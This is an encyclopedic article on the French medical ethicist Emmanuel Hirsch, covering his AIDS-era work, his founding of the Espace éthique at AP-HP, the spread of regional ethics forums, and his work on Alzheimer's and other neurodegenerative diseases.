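# Emmanuel Hirsch: French medical ethicist and founder of the Espace éthique

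## Philosophy, AIDS and radio: Hirsch's work before 1995

Emmanuel Hirsch (born 1953) is a French philosopher and professor emeritus of medical ethics at Université Paris-Saclay. In 1995 he founded the Espace éthique, a forum for teaching, discussion and research on the ethics of care, at Assistance publique–Hôpitaux de Paris (AP-HP), the public hospital group of Paris and its region. Parliament adopted the model in its 2004 bioethics law, and each French region now has its own forum. Hirsch's reputation in French medical ethics rests more on that institution than on any doctrine. Before founding it, he worked in philosophy, radio and the movement against AIDS. Much of the public record of those years comes from Hirsch himself or from his university's portrait of him, *Emmanuel Hirsch* (2025). The best outside witness is Daniel Defert, the sociologist who founded the AIDS association AIDES.

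### Doctors, experts and the first bioethics laws

At the start of the 1980s, French doctors largely handled medical ethics themselves. Inserm, the state institute for medical research, had had an ethics committee since 1974. Its members, six hospital doctors with university posts and one research director, assessed the institute's own projects. The committee left few traces, according to the history by Duée, Didier and Delfraissy (2024), in *De l'éthique au droit*. A few hospitals, mostly in Paris, had their own ethics bodies. The first French baby conceived in vitro was born in February 1982, and the gynaecologist René Frydman later recalled that he and his colleague Jacques Testart had doubted whether an ethics committee would help them. Frydman saw the matter as fairly simple because he was a doctor with a man and a woman before him who had trouble conceiving.

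A year later the government created the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), the world's first national ethics committee. A decree of 23 February 1983 gave it the job of issuing opinions on the moral problems raised by research in biology, medicine and health. It can only advise. The President of the Republic appoints its head and several members from the main philosophical and spiritual traditions, while ministers, Parliament, the high courts and research institutions propose most of the others. Its first president was Jean Bernard, who had chaired the Inserm committee. The CCNE was broader than its predecessor, but Duée and colleagues, one of whom was its president when they wrote, describe it as a gathering of specialists rather than a citizens' committee. Associations of patients, disabled people and families got reserved seats only in 2021.

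Legislation came more slowly. By the end of 1986 the CCNE had issued opinions on prenatal diagnosis, embryo research and trials of new treatments, and it complained to the Prime Minister that little had followed from them. He asked the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on law, to study what legislation might do. Its study appeared in 1988, followed by two more reports and a bill that the Senate never found time to discuss. Parliament finally passed three laws in 1994. One dealt with respect for the human body in the civil code, another with organ and tissue donation, assisted reproduction and prenatal diagnosis, and the third with personal data in health research. The press called them the bioethics laws, and the name stuck, although none of them had the word "ethics" in its title. Parliament revised them in 2004, 2011 and 2021.

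The new committee and laws dealt mainly with what science had made possible, while Hirsch's early work started from the meeting between a sick person and whoever responds to them.

### The thesis and the interview with Levinas

Hirsch's teacher was the philosopher Claude Bruaire, who wrote on the ethics of medicine and biomedical research. Université Paris-Saclay calls Bruaire's influence on him "defining". Until his death in 1986, Bruaire supported Hirsch's doctoral research at Université Paris-Sorbonne on morality, ethics and the figure of the doctor. Hirsch defended the thesis in 1988, according to Université Paris-Saclay. Éditions du Cerf in Paris published it in 1990 as *Médecine et éthique: Le devoir d'humanité* ("Medicine and Ethics: The Duty of Humanity").

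Scholars still cite the book for Hirsch's conversation with Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher for whom ethics begins in the encounter with another person's face. Levinas told him that suffering shuts people inside themselves but also contains a cry, a sigh, a complaint. He called this the first prayer, a first word addressed to someone absent. For Levinas, the doctor is the one who hears it, so the first response to another person's call for help may be a doctor's. He concluded that human beings as such have a "medical vocation".

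The passage matters because Levinas wrote almost nothing on medicine. *Levinas et le soin* (Pierron, Schumacher and Zielinski, 2019), a collection on Levinas and care, opens with it as evidence that he saw the relation between carer and patient as an exemplary case of ethics as he understood it. On this view, doctor and patient are unequal in two ways. The doctor has the knowledge, skill and power, but the patient has a moral authority over the doctor, whose responsibility begins before anyone has signed a consent form. This is quite different from the bioethics that developed in the 1970s around principles such as autonomy and justice, which tends to treat doctor and patient as independent parties to an agreement.

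There are good reasons to doubt that Levinas's philosophy is enough on its own for a medical ethics. Lazare Benaroyo, writing in the same collection, argues that it explains why a carer should respond at all but was never meant as a basis for clinical judgement, which still needs rules and deliberation about the particular case. Jean-Philippe Pierron worries that in a hospital, Levinas's description of the self as a "hostage" of the other person can sound like an endorsement of carers working themselves to exhaustion.

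Hirsch asked the questions in the interview and the answers are Levinas's, but a subtitle about a duty of humanity suggests that Hirsch accepted at least the starting point, an obligation to the person who suffers that comes before any rule. He was still using Levinas's vocabulary in 2025, when he gave a book on kindness the subtitle "Reinventing an ethics of hospitality". Hospitality is one of Levinas's terms.

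### Forty-two volunteers

While Hirsch was working on his thesis, the AIDS epidemic made these questions practical. The disease killed quickly and fell hardest on people who already faced discrimination, including gay men, immigrants and drug users. Societies had historically responded to epidemics by isolating the sick. According to an essay in La Vie des idées (2014), the first AIDS activists rejected this response, partly because they had absorbed the criticism of medical power that followed the protests of May 1968.

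Defert was one of them. In September 1984, after the death of his companion, the philosopher Michel Foucault, he wrote to a few friends to propose "a place of reflection, solidarity and transformation". The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du médecin quotes the letter in *Principe de réalité plutôt que principe de précaution*. AIDES began at the end of that year with Defert as its first president, according to Manac'h, Girard and Soriat (2023), who research the association's history. France then had 290 known AIDS cases.

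The founders' approach helps explain what Hirsch later took from them. Speaking in Marseille, Defert (1992, *Sida, engagement, solidarité*) recalled turning down a press conference for the launch because the members did not yet know anything. He proposed opening a telephone line instead, predicting that within three months they would know more about the epidemic than anyone. Journalists were soon asking to work on the line themselves in order to learn. Defert also wanted the public to see his volunteers as experts and not merely as kind people, since kindness implied a pitiable patient. For the same reason, AIDES replaced *bénévole*, the usual French word for an unpaid helper, which suggested middle-class charity, with *volontaire*.

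Hirsch's book on the association, *Aides. Solidaires*, came out in 1991. He recorded the personal testimony of 42 volunteers from the Paris branch. Defert, who gave that figure, recommended the book to his Marseille audience within about a year of its publication. He also drew on it for his own finding that very few of the 42 had any history of activism. One had survived deportation to Auschwitz at fourteen, and the thinness of his sick friends reminded him of the camp. Defert credited Hirsch with observing that the word *volontaire* let it be understood that people were gay, drug users or HIV-positive without their having to declare it. Defert was hardly neutral about a book on his own association, but his account confirms, independently of Hirsch, how Hirsch worked and that the people he wrote about took the book seriously.

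Hirsch's *Aides. Solidaires* (2024), an enlarged edition, has 720 pages and prefaces by the virologist Françoise Barré-Sinoussi and by Jonathan Mann, who led the World Health Organization's first AIDS programme.

Hirsch was also involved with another AIDS association, Arcat-Sida, and Université Paris-Saclay lists him as its president from 1995 to 1998. Bruno Spire, president of AIDES from 2007 to 2015, says in an interview (Majka and Spire, *AIDES is an organization of seroconcerned people*) that around the end of the 1980s some of the professionals in AIDES wanted to turn it into an organisation of doctors and social workers. Defert wanted people who lived with the epidemic to stay in charge, and the professionals left. Spire associates Arcat-Sida with them. He grants that they provide services very well but says that they had no political weight, a judgement one would expect from a former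 head of AIDES. Hirsch had recorded the volunteers of AIDES before he presided over the more professional Arcat-Sida, which may help to explain why the forum he built brought carers and patients together without putting either group in charge.

According to the university, Hirsch also edited a television magazine on AIDS for the public channel France 3 and signed an ethical charter for research in developing countries with the immunologist Michel Kazatchkine. The charter, which followed consultations in several African countries, called for a collective approach that respected fundamental rights and fitted local conditions.

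### What the associations changed

At first medicine had almost nothing to offer people with AIDS, which weakened the usual reason for leaving decisions to doctors. The anthropologist Sandrine Musso says in CNRS Le Journal's *De l'angoisse à la lutte, une histoire du sida* that from the earliest years many patients claimed expertise from their own experience and asked for a part in the political decisions about them. Defert told the world AIDS conference in June 1989 that the patient "has become a social reformer", in a speech excerpted in Le Quotidien du médecin's *Les personnes atteintes de sida ne sont-elles pas…*.

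Spire gives an example of what such expertise can do. In the early days of antiretroviral drugs, AIDES ran weekends at which patients talked about their treatment. One man, who weighed perhaps 40 kilos, had refused every drug his doctor proposed because he believed the companies only wanted profit. After two days of listening to the other patients, he changed his mind and asked his doctor for one particular medicine. When Spire met him a year later, he had recovered from most of his problems.

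The associations wanted hospitals and ministries to take this kind of knowledge into account as well. This led to what the French call *démocratie sanitaire* (health democracy), in which patients and their associations share in decisions on care and health policy. It became part of French law through the act of 4 March 2002 on patients' rights and the quality of the health system. According to Majka and Spire, doctors must now inform patients fully, and patients' representatives sit on hospital boards. Spire compares these representatives to trade unionists and says that people with HIV led the fight for these rights and won them for every patient. This is AIDES's view, but Roselyne Bachelot, as health minister, also credited the AIDS associations with creating a new relationship between carers and patients.

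It is harder to tell how much Hirsch himself contributed to the law. His university says he contributed to the debate that led to it, which could mean a lot or a little. He did write on the subject in *La révolution hospitalière* (2002), subtitled "a democracy of care", which has a preface by Claude Évin, a former health minister. In July 2018 he told a parliamentary mission on bioethics that the law had become obsolete, according to the Assemblée nationale's transcript, *Audition de M. Emmanuel Hirsch* (2018). He argued that the law dealt only with people who were already ill and neglected chronic illness and vulnerability, at a time when genetic prediction was starting to make healthy people responsible for diseases they did not yet have.

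### Listening as a method

Palliative care, which relieves pain and distress when medicine can no longer cure, was taking shape in France in the same years. Université Paris-Saclay says that Hirsch took part in its emergence but does not name a post or project. A story that Defert told in Marseille shows the overlap with AIDS. A patient with a month to live had come to Paris to tell the managers of home-care services what people with AIDS needed. The women in the room, unaware that one of these patients was sitting beside them, said they would feel awkward meeting them.

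Hirsch was also a broadcaster. The university reports that he worked from 1983 to 1998 for France Culture, the public radio station for ideas and the arts, where he produced *Vivre l'éthique* ("Living ethics") and coordinated *Les Chemins de la connaissance* ("Paths to knowledge"). The radio work probably shaped his books. The best-known pages of *Médecine et éthique* are an interview, and *Aides. Solidaires* grew out of recorded testimony.

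By his own account, the AIDS years gave Hirsch the idea behind the Espace éthique. He told the deputies in 2018 that people in the field and in associations have an "intelligence du réel", a grasp of how things really are, and he contrasted a rather theoretical ethics "from above" with one built "from below". He was looking back 23 years as the founder, and such memories tend to be tidy. But he already held this view in 2010, when his editorial *Donner vie à l'éthique au cœur du soin* warned against giving questionable authority to a few specialists in ethics. The idea did not originate with him, since Defert was training volunteers to be experts in the 1980s.

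Hirsch did soften it, though. In AIDES the volunteers hold the power. They elect the board, and Spire wants doctors to remain "technical" staff, like the accountants. Hirsch told the deputies that the knowledge of people close to illness should inform those who run institutions and, above all, politicians, who would still make the decisions. He also still valued experts. At the same hearing he complained that the organisers of that year's public consultation on bioethics had not called on intellectuals beforehand, and that the regional debates had mostly produced statements of the obvious.

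## How the Espace éthique was founded and how it works

AP-HP had ethics committees long before it had a forum. It created a central committee in 1981, two years before the government set up the CCNE, to consider the ethical side of certain medical and biological activities, and twelve local committees followed in individual hospitals. According to the Archives de l'Assistance publique - Hôpitaux de Paris, their work shrank from 1988 to examining the protocols of treatment trials. Such work is not much help to a ward team that disagrees about how to treat a dying patient. In December 1988 Parliament passed the Huriet law, which set up official committees to protect people who take part in medical research, and the CCNE later judged that the law had left the local committees with less to discuss.

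The Espace éthique replaced the local committees in March 1995. It was open to everyone and covered all of AP-HP's work.

### Who founded it

Hirsch told deputies in 2018 that he had created the Espace éthique in the spirit of the AIDS years, although in the Assemblée nationale's transcript he also says that "we" came up with the idea. Jean-François Mattei, health minister in the early 2000s, credited Alain Cordier. In a letter asking Cordier to chair a commission on ethics in the health professions, Mattei reminded him that he had created an ethics space as director general of AP-HP. The letter opens the report of the Commission Ethique et Professions de Santé (2003), usually called the Cordier report. The CCNE also named Cordier as the founder in its opinion 84, *Opinion on education in medical ethics* (2004).

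These claims can be reconciled. A forum inside a public hospital group needs premises, posts and a decision from management, and Cordier was in a position to provide them. Hirsch directed the forum from the start and shaped its character. Mattei was also writing to a man whose help he wanted. In the least supported account, the physician Didier Sicard co-founded the forum with Hirsch, but the CCNE named Cordier alone as founder while Sicard was its president.

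### From a question to a course

The forum takes requests from health professionals and from associations active in medicine and social care, according to its English presentation (Espace éthique/IDF, 2019). The requests usually concern questions these people have met at work. Staff may respond with advice, a training session or a meeting. They also provide methods, documents and practical support to people who want to study a practice themselves.

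People who share a concern can then form a group. According to the CCNE, the groups form by interest or expertise around a subject such as pain or disability, and they include lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and members of associations as well as carers. The early groups left lists of participants, minutes, letters and working papers. When Cordier's commission outlined the forums it wanted in other regions, it thought a group's only obligation should be to keep a written record of its discussion.

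The forum shares what its groups learn through seminars, conferences, university courses, a website and a series of books published by Érès. It also runs a documentation centre. By 2003 it had divided this work into two branches. An institute offered university training, including to people from outside AP-HP, and an "observatory" brought together the discussion work, which had begun as small reflection cells and became thematic groups and then seminars.

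The forum does not rule on cases. The CCNE said explicitly that the groups were meant to let people think about their work at a distance from it, not to issue directives or recommendations when a clinical situation was urgent or a decision had to be made at once. It also explained that *espace* referred first to actual rooms in a hospital, and second to the freedom to speak in them.

The AP-HP archives hold the papers of some forty groups from 1995 to 2004, and their subjects show the effect of this freedom. Some were standard bioethical topics, such as assisted reproduction, genetics, organ removal and clinical research. Many others would probably never have reached a national committee, including hospital mortuaries, the professional ethics of radiographers, the responsibility of librarians, doctors with foreign diplomas, the management of the property of people under guardianship, and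 alternatives to prison. Hirsch told the deputies that the forum had also discussed transsexuality as early as 1996. He conceded that some might think the question minor beside genomics, but he considered it fundamental because it concerned personal rights and discrimination.

The effects of all this are much harder to judge. According to the Cordier report, nearly 12,000 people had attended the forum by 2003, and it had a network of 6,000 correspondents. About 30% of those who attended came from outside AP-HP. The commission reported that individuals saw their own practice more clearly afterwards but admitted that the effect on teams was difficult to measure. Staff also talked at the forum about what was going wrong in their hospitals, and the commission saw that it could therefore warn managers, a use nobody had planned. The commission's chairman had helped to create the forum and its account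 is favourable, so its admission about teams is more telling than the attendance figures.

### From Paris to every region

Marseille's public hospitals were the first to copy the model, and in 1999 the two forums set up a federation based at the Paris forum. Amiens had also recently copied the model when Cordier's commission reported to Mattei in May 2003.

The commission had 11 members, seven of them physicians. It distinguished between expert advice on a particular decision, general rules or guidance such as the law and the opinions of the CCNE, and reflection by carers on their own work. It considered all three necessary but clearly preferred the last, since no expert can do another person's moral thinking for them. It did not want France to develop American-style professional ethicists, whose presence might reassure a team without making it think. It recommended that every region have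 a forum in a university hospital within five years. The existing two would come first, followed by three new ones in the east, west and north. It added that this would work only if the professionals themselves led the effort.

In its opinion 84, the CCNE agreed that each region should have at least one forum. Cordier's commission had also suggested that the CCNE write a national charter on how the forums should operate. The committee replied that it had no power to set standards and left the organisers free to choose their methods.

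The bioethics law of 6 August 2004 put the idea into the public health code. It provides for regional or interregional ethics spaces, linked to university hospitals, for training, documentation and discussion between disciplines. These spaces also collect information on how carers deal with ethical questions. The law follows the Paris model closely. The decree that put it into practice came only in 2012, and the Espace éthique became the official forum for the Île-de-France region, which includes Paris, in 2013.

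In February 2005 the deputy Jean-Pierre Abelin asked the health minister, in *Question écrite n° 57524*, what he intended to do with the Espace éthique. Abelin feared that local ethics committees, the kind of body the forum had replaced ten years earlier, would take its place and scatter its work.

The Cordier commission had proposed that directors of regional forums serve limited, renewable terms. Hirsch stayed for 27 years, until 2022. He told the deputies in July 2018 that he should have left that April to concentrate on the university, but had agreed to stay and reinvent a model that dated from 1995.

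### The 2018 consultation

The regional forums are also responsible for organising public debate. Their largest task of this kind was the 2018 États généraux de la bioéthique, the national consultation held before Parliament revised the bioethics laws. The CCNE asked the forums to run the debates in their regions and then wrote a report on the results.

In Île-de-France, Hirsch's team approached the biomedical questions mainly through new technologies. It also visited a secondary school that he described as far from the privileged schools of the French elite, where final-year pupils worked on organ transplants. Hirsch found their thinking on solidarity and giving philosophically and politically impressive. For the autumn, the forum planned a people's university of bioethics, open to the public, and a series of meetings to follow Parliament's work.

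He was nevertheless one of the harshest critics of the consultation. He thought the CCNE should have organised the debates itself instead of handing them to the regional forums, and that the consultation was not what the law had defined. He told the deputies that the CCNE's report was more interesting than some of the events the forums had held in schools and cinemas. He thought the CNIL, France's data protection authority, had done better with about a hundred debates on algorithms and citizens' juries that followed strict rules. The mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani had consulted international experts for his report on artificial intelligence, which came out during the consultation. Hirsch said the report had devalued the forums' work.

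Hirsch's objection is surprising, and partly inconsistent, given that he wanted an ethics "from below" and his own best example was an event in a school. But he objected largely to the method. An open meeting takes whoever turns up, and they may have had no time to learn about the subject, whereas the members of a citizens' jury are selected and study a question before answering it. At the same hearing, the deputy Jean-Louis Touraine, the mission's rapporteur, pointed out that only a very small share of the population took part in such consultations. The forum's usual method relies on people who know a problem from their work or their illness. Very few members of the public know embryo research that way, so there was less reason to expect the method to work.

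### Clinical ethics consultation

By then, another approach, clinical ethics consultation, had reached AP-HP. A person or team from outside the ward advises on a particular patient's case before the doctors decide. The approach comes from the United States, where the physician Mark Siegler developed it in Chicago as a part of medicine. In his method, the doctor considers the medical facts, the patient's preferences and quality of life, and the wider context.

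Cochin hospital in Paris opened France's first centre of this kind in September 2002, as an experiment. The health minister said in his reply to Jean Tiberi's *Question écrite n° 15985* (2003) that the centre had received more than twenty requests, half from carers and half from patients and their families. The requests concerned the end of life, assisted reproduction, transplants and disability.

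Perrine Galmiche's *Les consultations d'éthique clinique en France* (2024) links consultation to the patients' rights law of March 2002 and presents it as a tool of health democracy. The consultants meet the patient, the relatives and the carers, discuss the case with people from outside medicine, such as lawyers and philosophers, and report back to those who asked. They do not make the decision. Galmiche works at AP-HP's clinical ethics centre, the successor to the Cochin centre, so she is describing her own field. Her basic point is still hard to dispute, because an ethics course next spring cannot help a patient whose treatment may stop this week.

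The opponents worried mostly about responsibility. Cordier's commission thought that expert advice, taken alone, might take the decision away from those who had to answer for it. The CCNE saw a risk that people would treat a clinical ethics centre as the authority on what is ethical. It was willing to encourage such centres if experience showed that doctors did not give up their responsibility.

Marc Guerrier's *L'éthique clinique en débat* (2005) made the fullest case against reducing clinical ethics to consultation. Guerrier was no more neutral than Galmiche, since he worked at the Espace éthique and in its attached university department, an affiliation he also gave in *Hospital based ethics, current situation in France* (2006). He thought consultation made sense only where carers had already learned to see the ethical side of their work, and argued that it otherwise runs into paradoxes.

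One objection, that professionals who can judge whether a consultant's method is sound could presumably do the analysis themselves, is not very convincing. Doctors often ask for second opinions even though they can think for themselves, and a patient who disagrees with the whole team may want someone from outside it.

Guerrier also pointed out that consultation is useless where it may matter most, because a team that sees no ethical problem will not ask for help. This is a better argument, but it assumes that only the team can ask. At Cochin, half of the first requests came from patients and families, who can notice a problem that the doctors have missed. The argument is stronger against services that accept requests only from staff. In Galmiche's 2023 survey of French ethics bodies, only 13 of the 26 that said they practised consultation accepted requests from patients or relatives.

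His last objection was that hospitals were widely using these methods although nobody had properly evaluated them. He cited the American physician Ellen Fox, who had warned that research might find little benefit or even harm. The criticism was fair in 2005, but it also applied to his own employer, given what the Cordier report had said about measuring the forum's effect on teams.

Guerrier instead wanted wards to choose their own subjects and methods, with outside support. He noted that they already consult informally, when a psychologist, a nurse or a member of the palliative care team helps the others think through a decision. A hospital could have both this and a consultation service, and the two were never entirely distinct. The forum itself lists "counsel" and "consultations" among the ways it responds to requests. When Covid-19 arrived, the CCNE recommended that hospitals set up ethical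 support units and draw on the experience of both the regional forums and the clinical ethics groups.

Many of these units outlived the crisis. Galmiche received usable answers from 38 bodies, of which nine were founded in 2020 or later and sixteen had no funding. Her figures do not measure how common consultation is in France, because the questionnaire spread from contact to contact and those already interested were more likely to answer. The five teams that designed the questionnaire also filled it in.

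### The people who do not come

*Typologie et fonctionnement des espaces de discussion éthique en France* (2023), by Côme Bommier and Laura Simon, was the first study to describe France's various ethics bodies from the inside. Between November 2020 and June 2021, they held 21 interviews with members of eleven bodies, including the Île-de-France forum, the Cochin centre and the CCNE. They excluded one interview because the interviewee's organisation turned out to deal only with research protocols.

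The regional forums in the study had between five and eight paid staff and about thirty volunteers, roughly half of whom missed any given meeting. Members of the different bodies said such absences occurred because doctors had to take the time from their patients, and nurses and other staff sometimes had to use their days off. Few of those interviewed felt that colleagues or universities valued the work. One doctor said the bodies gave people who were already interested something to think about but failed to reach those who needed it most.

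That is Guerrier's second paradox again, applied to discussion groups as well as consultants. A forum that relies on volunteers will mostly attract people who already worry about ethics. The evidence is thin, however. Bommier and Simon used a convenience sample, and they took notes instead of recording because they expected people to censor themselves on political questions. Both belonged to the ethics commission of the French haematology society, one of the bodies they studied. They don't say which body each quoted speaker came from, so the doctor's remark may not be about the Paris forum.

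AP-HP's own enquiries had similar results. *Proposition d'un plan d'action* (Bénédicte Lombart, Marie-France Mamzer and Jean-François Alexandra, 2026) sets out a new structure for ethics in the hospital group. Two infirmary staff, interviewed together, said they did not know how to contact an ethics committee or what it was for. A survey of local ethics bodies in 2023 and 2024 received 18 replies. Fifteen of the bodies were no more than five years old, and 13 took requests about difficult cases. They complained of having no set working time and little recognition from the institution.

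The plan, dated January 2026, would give each hospital an ethics unit led jointly by a doctor and someone from another profession. Staff could bring cases to the unit for discussion, but it would have no power to decide them. Each group of university hospitals would have a commission to support these units, and a central commission called CARE would meet two or three times a year to issue general recommendations and organise training. AP-HP is therefore returning to the 1980s arrangement of a central body and local ones, although the new bodies are meant for daily care rather than trial protocols.

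The Espace éthique has a role in this design, though not the central one. Its representatives would sit on CARE by right and connect AP-HP with the CCNE, while the clinical ethics centre would be a permanent guest. Local units would use the forum's courses and its guide to running an ethics group. Some of the bodies that answered the survey had reservations about the central commission, fearing that too much harmonisation would silence dissenting opinions or that headquarters would take positions without consulting the people on the wards.

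## The university chair, the national space on neurodegenerative diseases and the edited books

The forum could run seminars on its own but needed a university to award degrees. Université Paris-Sud, now Université Paris-Saclay, recruited Hirsch in 2000. The forum's papers for 2000 and 2001 already include a directory of graduates, according to the inventory by AP-HP (2020).

Université Paris-Saclay lists Hirsch's first post in English as "associate professor". The French title was probably *professeur associé*, a post for people who also work outside the university. An article on research ethics from Université Paris-Saclay uses the same English title for Fabrice Gzil, a philosopher who co-directs the Espace éthique. An Inserm conference programme (2023) calls Gzil *professeur associé*. Such a post would also have suited Hirsch because he was running a forum at AP-HP.

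Hirsch founded a department of research in ethics in September 2003, according to Espace éthique/IDF, and became a full professor in 2006. By May 2024 he was emeritus but still belonged to the research team that grew out of the department, according to CESP's *Emmanuel Hirsch guest on France Inter* (2024). CESP is the epidemiology and public health research centre that houses the team.

### Teaching people who already had jobs

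The department taught mainly people who were already working. According to Espace éthique/Île-de-France's *Programme & formations universitaires* (2015), the department grouped classes into a few days a month from October to June so that students could keep their jobs. Nurses, doctors, midwives, social workers, hospital administrators and members of patients' associations could apply. A diploma on bereavement was also open to funeral workers and religious leaders.

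The department offered three such diplomas in 2015/16, as well as a master's degree and a doctorate. In the first year of the master's, 30 to 40 students studied philosophy, human rights, bioethics law and the theory of knowledge. In the second year they specialised in care, research or the psychology of cancer, the last with the Institut Gustave Roussy, a cancer hospital outside Paris. Twenty people were working on doctorates in 2014, and twelve had completed one since 2008.

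Hirsch wrote in the prospectus that the "demand for ethics" grew every year. Some of this demand had a practical cause. The Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the public body that certifies French hospitals, looks at how they identify ethical questions, and one of the diplomas trained staff to lead this work. A hospital might send a nurse on the course out of concern for ethics or to prepare for an inspection, and it is impossible to tell which from enrolment figures.

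The teaching was less partisan than the forum's past dispute over clinical ethics consultation might suggest. CESP's *Research in Ethics and Epistemology* lists Perrine Galmiche, who defends consultation, among the team's doctoral students. The department has continued since Hirsch stopped leading it. Gzil and Virginie Ponelle, the forum's other co-director, run a diploma for 2026/27, according to Espace éthique/Île-de-France's *DU Éthique, soin, santé et société*.

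From 2010 to 2012 the forum was also one of the World Health Organization's collaborating centres for bioethics.

### Poléthis

In 2018 Gilles Bloch, then president of the university, asked Hirsch to set up and chair Poléthis, its council for research ethics and scientific integrity, though the university's article on research ethics dates the council's founding to 2017. Unlike the forum, which had been built around carers, Poléthis was meant for scientists. With the law professor Frédérique Coulée, Hirsch organised training in research ethics for doctoral students and a programme of symposia, two of which led to books.

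The university relaunched the council in June 2023 under Nathalie Guichard, a professor of management. It now relies on a research ethics committee of about thirty members, who meet every month. Two members study each project and present its ethical problems to the others, and the committee then sends the researchers an advisory opinion. The committee reviews studies that fall outside the French law on research involving human subjects, for example in sociology or virtual reality. Most of these studies carry very little risk, but researchers still need the opinion because few journals will publish a study on people without one.

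This is close to the work AP-HP's local committees were doing when the forum replaced them. A committee that reviews protocols can check whether the volunteers in a particular study understood what they were agreeing to, which can't be done at a symposium.

### A national space for Alzheimer's disease

Hirsch's largest national task came from the government's Alzheimer plan for 2008–2012. The Ministère de la Santé estimated in its *Circulaire DHOS/O2/O1/DGS/MC3 no 2008-291 du 15 septembre 2008* (2008) that about 860,000 people in France had the disease. Several bodies were already discussing its ethics, but none collected or shared this work. Measure 38 of the plan therefore provided for a national ethics space.

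The ministry invited bids from regional ethics spaces and specialist memory centres. It offered €400,000 a year and required a documentation centre open to the public, two conferences during the plan and a team with at least one doctor. It also wanted debates on advance directives and on electronic bracelets that track patients' whereabouts, and research into the best conditions for finding out what a patient thinks.

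The Espace éthique received the mission in 2010, with Hirsch as director. At the opening, he said the central problem was how to involve people in a decision when their illness affects their ability to decide. In Le Quotidien du médecin's *Un modèle de réflexion*, he compared Alzheimer's with AIDS because medicine could do little about either and both called for solidarity. The comparison is limited because people with advanced Alzheimer's, unlike the volunteers of AIDES, often depend on relatives or carers to speak for them. A forum that relies on first-hand experience therefore has to decide whose experience those relatives or carers are describing.

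The first summer school, held in Aix-en-Provence in September 2011, addressed this problem under the title "choosing and deciding together". Its programme, described in Le Quotidien du médecin's *Pour une parole collective*, had about a hundred speakers over two days, including neurologists, lawyers and representatives of associations. One workshop covered how to assess a person's capacity to decide in daily life, and another covered how to take patients seriously even when they refuse care.

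The national team also presented a charter at Aix. It had revised a first version that a working group at the Paris forum wrote in 2007, before the Alzheimer plan existed. In his preface to the national space's (EREMA's) *Charte Alzheimer, éthique et société* (2011), Hirsch called the charter a national reference, although it was only just being launched. He described it as both a statement of principles and a practical document for care at home and in institutions.

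A later charter, on care in old age, better shows what such a text can do. The minister responsible for older people's autonomy asked Gzil, then the forum's deputy director, to write it in November 2020, according to Espace éthique/Île-de-France's *Charte éthique et accompagnement du grand âge* (2021). Under its display version, carers should listen to what a person knows, understands and expresses, inform the person honestly and respect his or her decisions. It also recognises a need for emotional and intimate life, which is easy to forget in a care home run to a timetable. The charter gives a team shared principles, but it does not settle what to do about a resident who refuses treatment without understanding the danger. Harder cases like this are left to meetings such as the Aix workshops.

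### From Alzheimer's to other diseases

The ministry had planned to judge the space by its activity, measured by the number of professionals and members of the public who used it and by its links, publications and events. The patients' association France Alzheimer counted the space's creation among the plan's real advances, according to Le Quotidien du médecin's *Un nouveau plan sera nécessaire*. The official evaluation of the plan proposed entrusting the work to the regional ethics spaces, as the deputy Denis Jacquat noted in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 36413*.

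The government's new plan for 2014–2019 added other neurodegenerative diseases, mainly Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis, and its measure 59 extended the national space's work to them. Hirsch also chaired the plan's steering committee for research, according to the health ministry's reply to Jacquat in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 36414*. This gave an ethicist a say in research policy, but it also made him partly responsible for research that his own forum might need to criticise.

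In *Éthique et maladies neuro-dégénératives* (2015), a special issue of Espace éthique's journal, the neurologist Roger Gil pointed out that neurodegenerative diseases differ greatly in their mechanisms and symptoms, but he thought they were all difficult to live with. Depression is common in both Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and people with multiple sclerosis have a much higher risk of suicide than the general population. Gil thought this shared difficulty might be the main ethical argument for a joint plan.

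The name was also disputed. In the same issue, Pascal Antoine defended the word "degenerative" because it describes what happens to the cells and not to the person. He thought "evolving" was too vague, since diabetes also evolves, and that softening the term might amount to lying by omission. If people insisted on changing it, he thought they should at least say "neuro-evolving". The national space later adopted *neuro-évolutives*. Two years after Hirsch had left, Espace éthique's *13e Université d'été Éthique et maladies neuro-évolutives* (2024) announced the space's thirteenth summer school under that name, in Marseille, on the dilemmas of patients and their families.

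### Whether to tell people early

In 2012 the forum and its university team joined DISTALZ, a publicly funded, multidisciplinary research programme on Alzheimer's. They led its research on early intervention and early diagnosis, and Hirsch sat on the programme's board, according to his biography at the CCNE.

The question is easiest when a person already has symptoms. The neurologist Bruno Dubois argued for early diagnosis partly because patients who complain about their memory are really worried, and sometimes the problem is only their attention. He also cited a 2006 survey in which 97% of French respondents wanted to know whether they had Alzheimer's, according to Le Quotidien du médecin's *Le diagnostic précoce d'Alzheimer fait toujours débat*. A diagnosis gives people access to care and services, and time to adapt and plan, according to the Ministère de la Santé's *Du droit au diagnostic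 à l'annonce du diagnostic*. Families can also learn to avoid situations that make the person's difficulties worse.

None of these benefits requires a cure, which matters because treatment has been disappointing. According to *Thérapies des maladies neurodégénératives* (2023), a briefing from OPECST, Parliament's science office, HAS concluded that the benefits of the existing Alzheimer's drugs did not outweigh their risks by enough to justify reimbursement. Patients and doctors regretted the decision.

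A diagnosis can also do harm, and some people would rather not know. Gil listed the frightening associations of the diseases' names among the possible causes of patients' depression. The 2014–2019 plan included measures to help people keep working and get insurance and credit, which suggests that a diagnosis can cause problems well before the illness does.

The case for telling people is much weaker when they have no symptoms. Researchers increasingly want to use biomarkers, which are measurable biological signs of the disease, to intervene before symptoms appear. HAS's *Parcours de soins des patients présentant un trouble neurocognitif* (2018) warned that the results are difficult to interpret and that it is hard to say what they mean for an individual. The 97% in Dubois's survey who wanted to know whether they had a disease had not said that they wanted to learn, while healthy, that they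 might develop one at some unknown date.

In the meantime, neurologists disagree about whether to offer the tests. Some want to offer them to patients who choose them, because doctors will improve the tests by using them. Others think it is too soon, given the limited treatments. Le Quotidien du médecin's *Comment les avancées scientifiques modifient-elles la prise en charge des maladies neuro-évolutives* reports that the experts are often both doctors and researchers, and that it is not always clear in which role they are speaking. This is probably the most serious difficulty. A trial of preventive treatment needs people at an early stage, so testing may help future patients even if it does nothing for the people tested, who should be told this before they agree.

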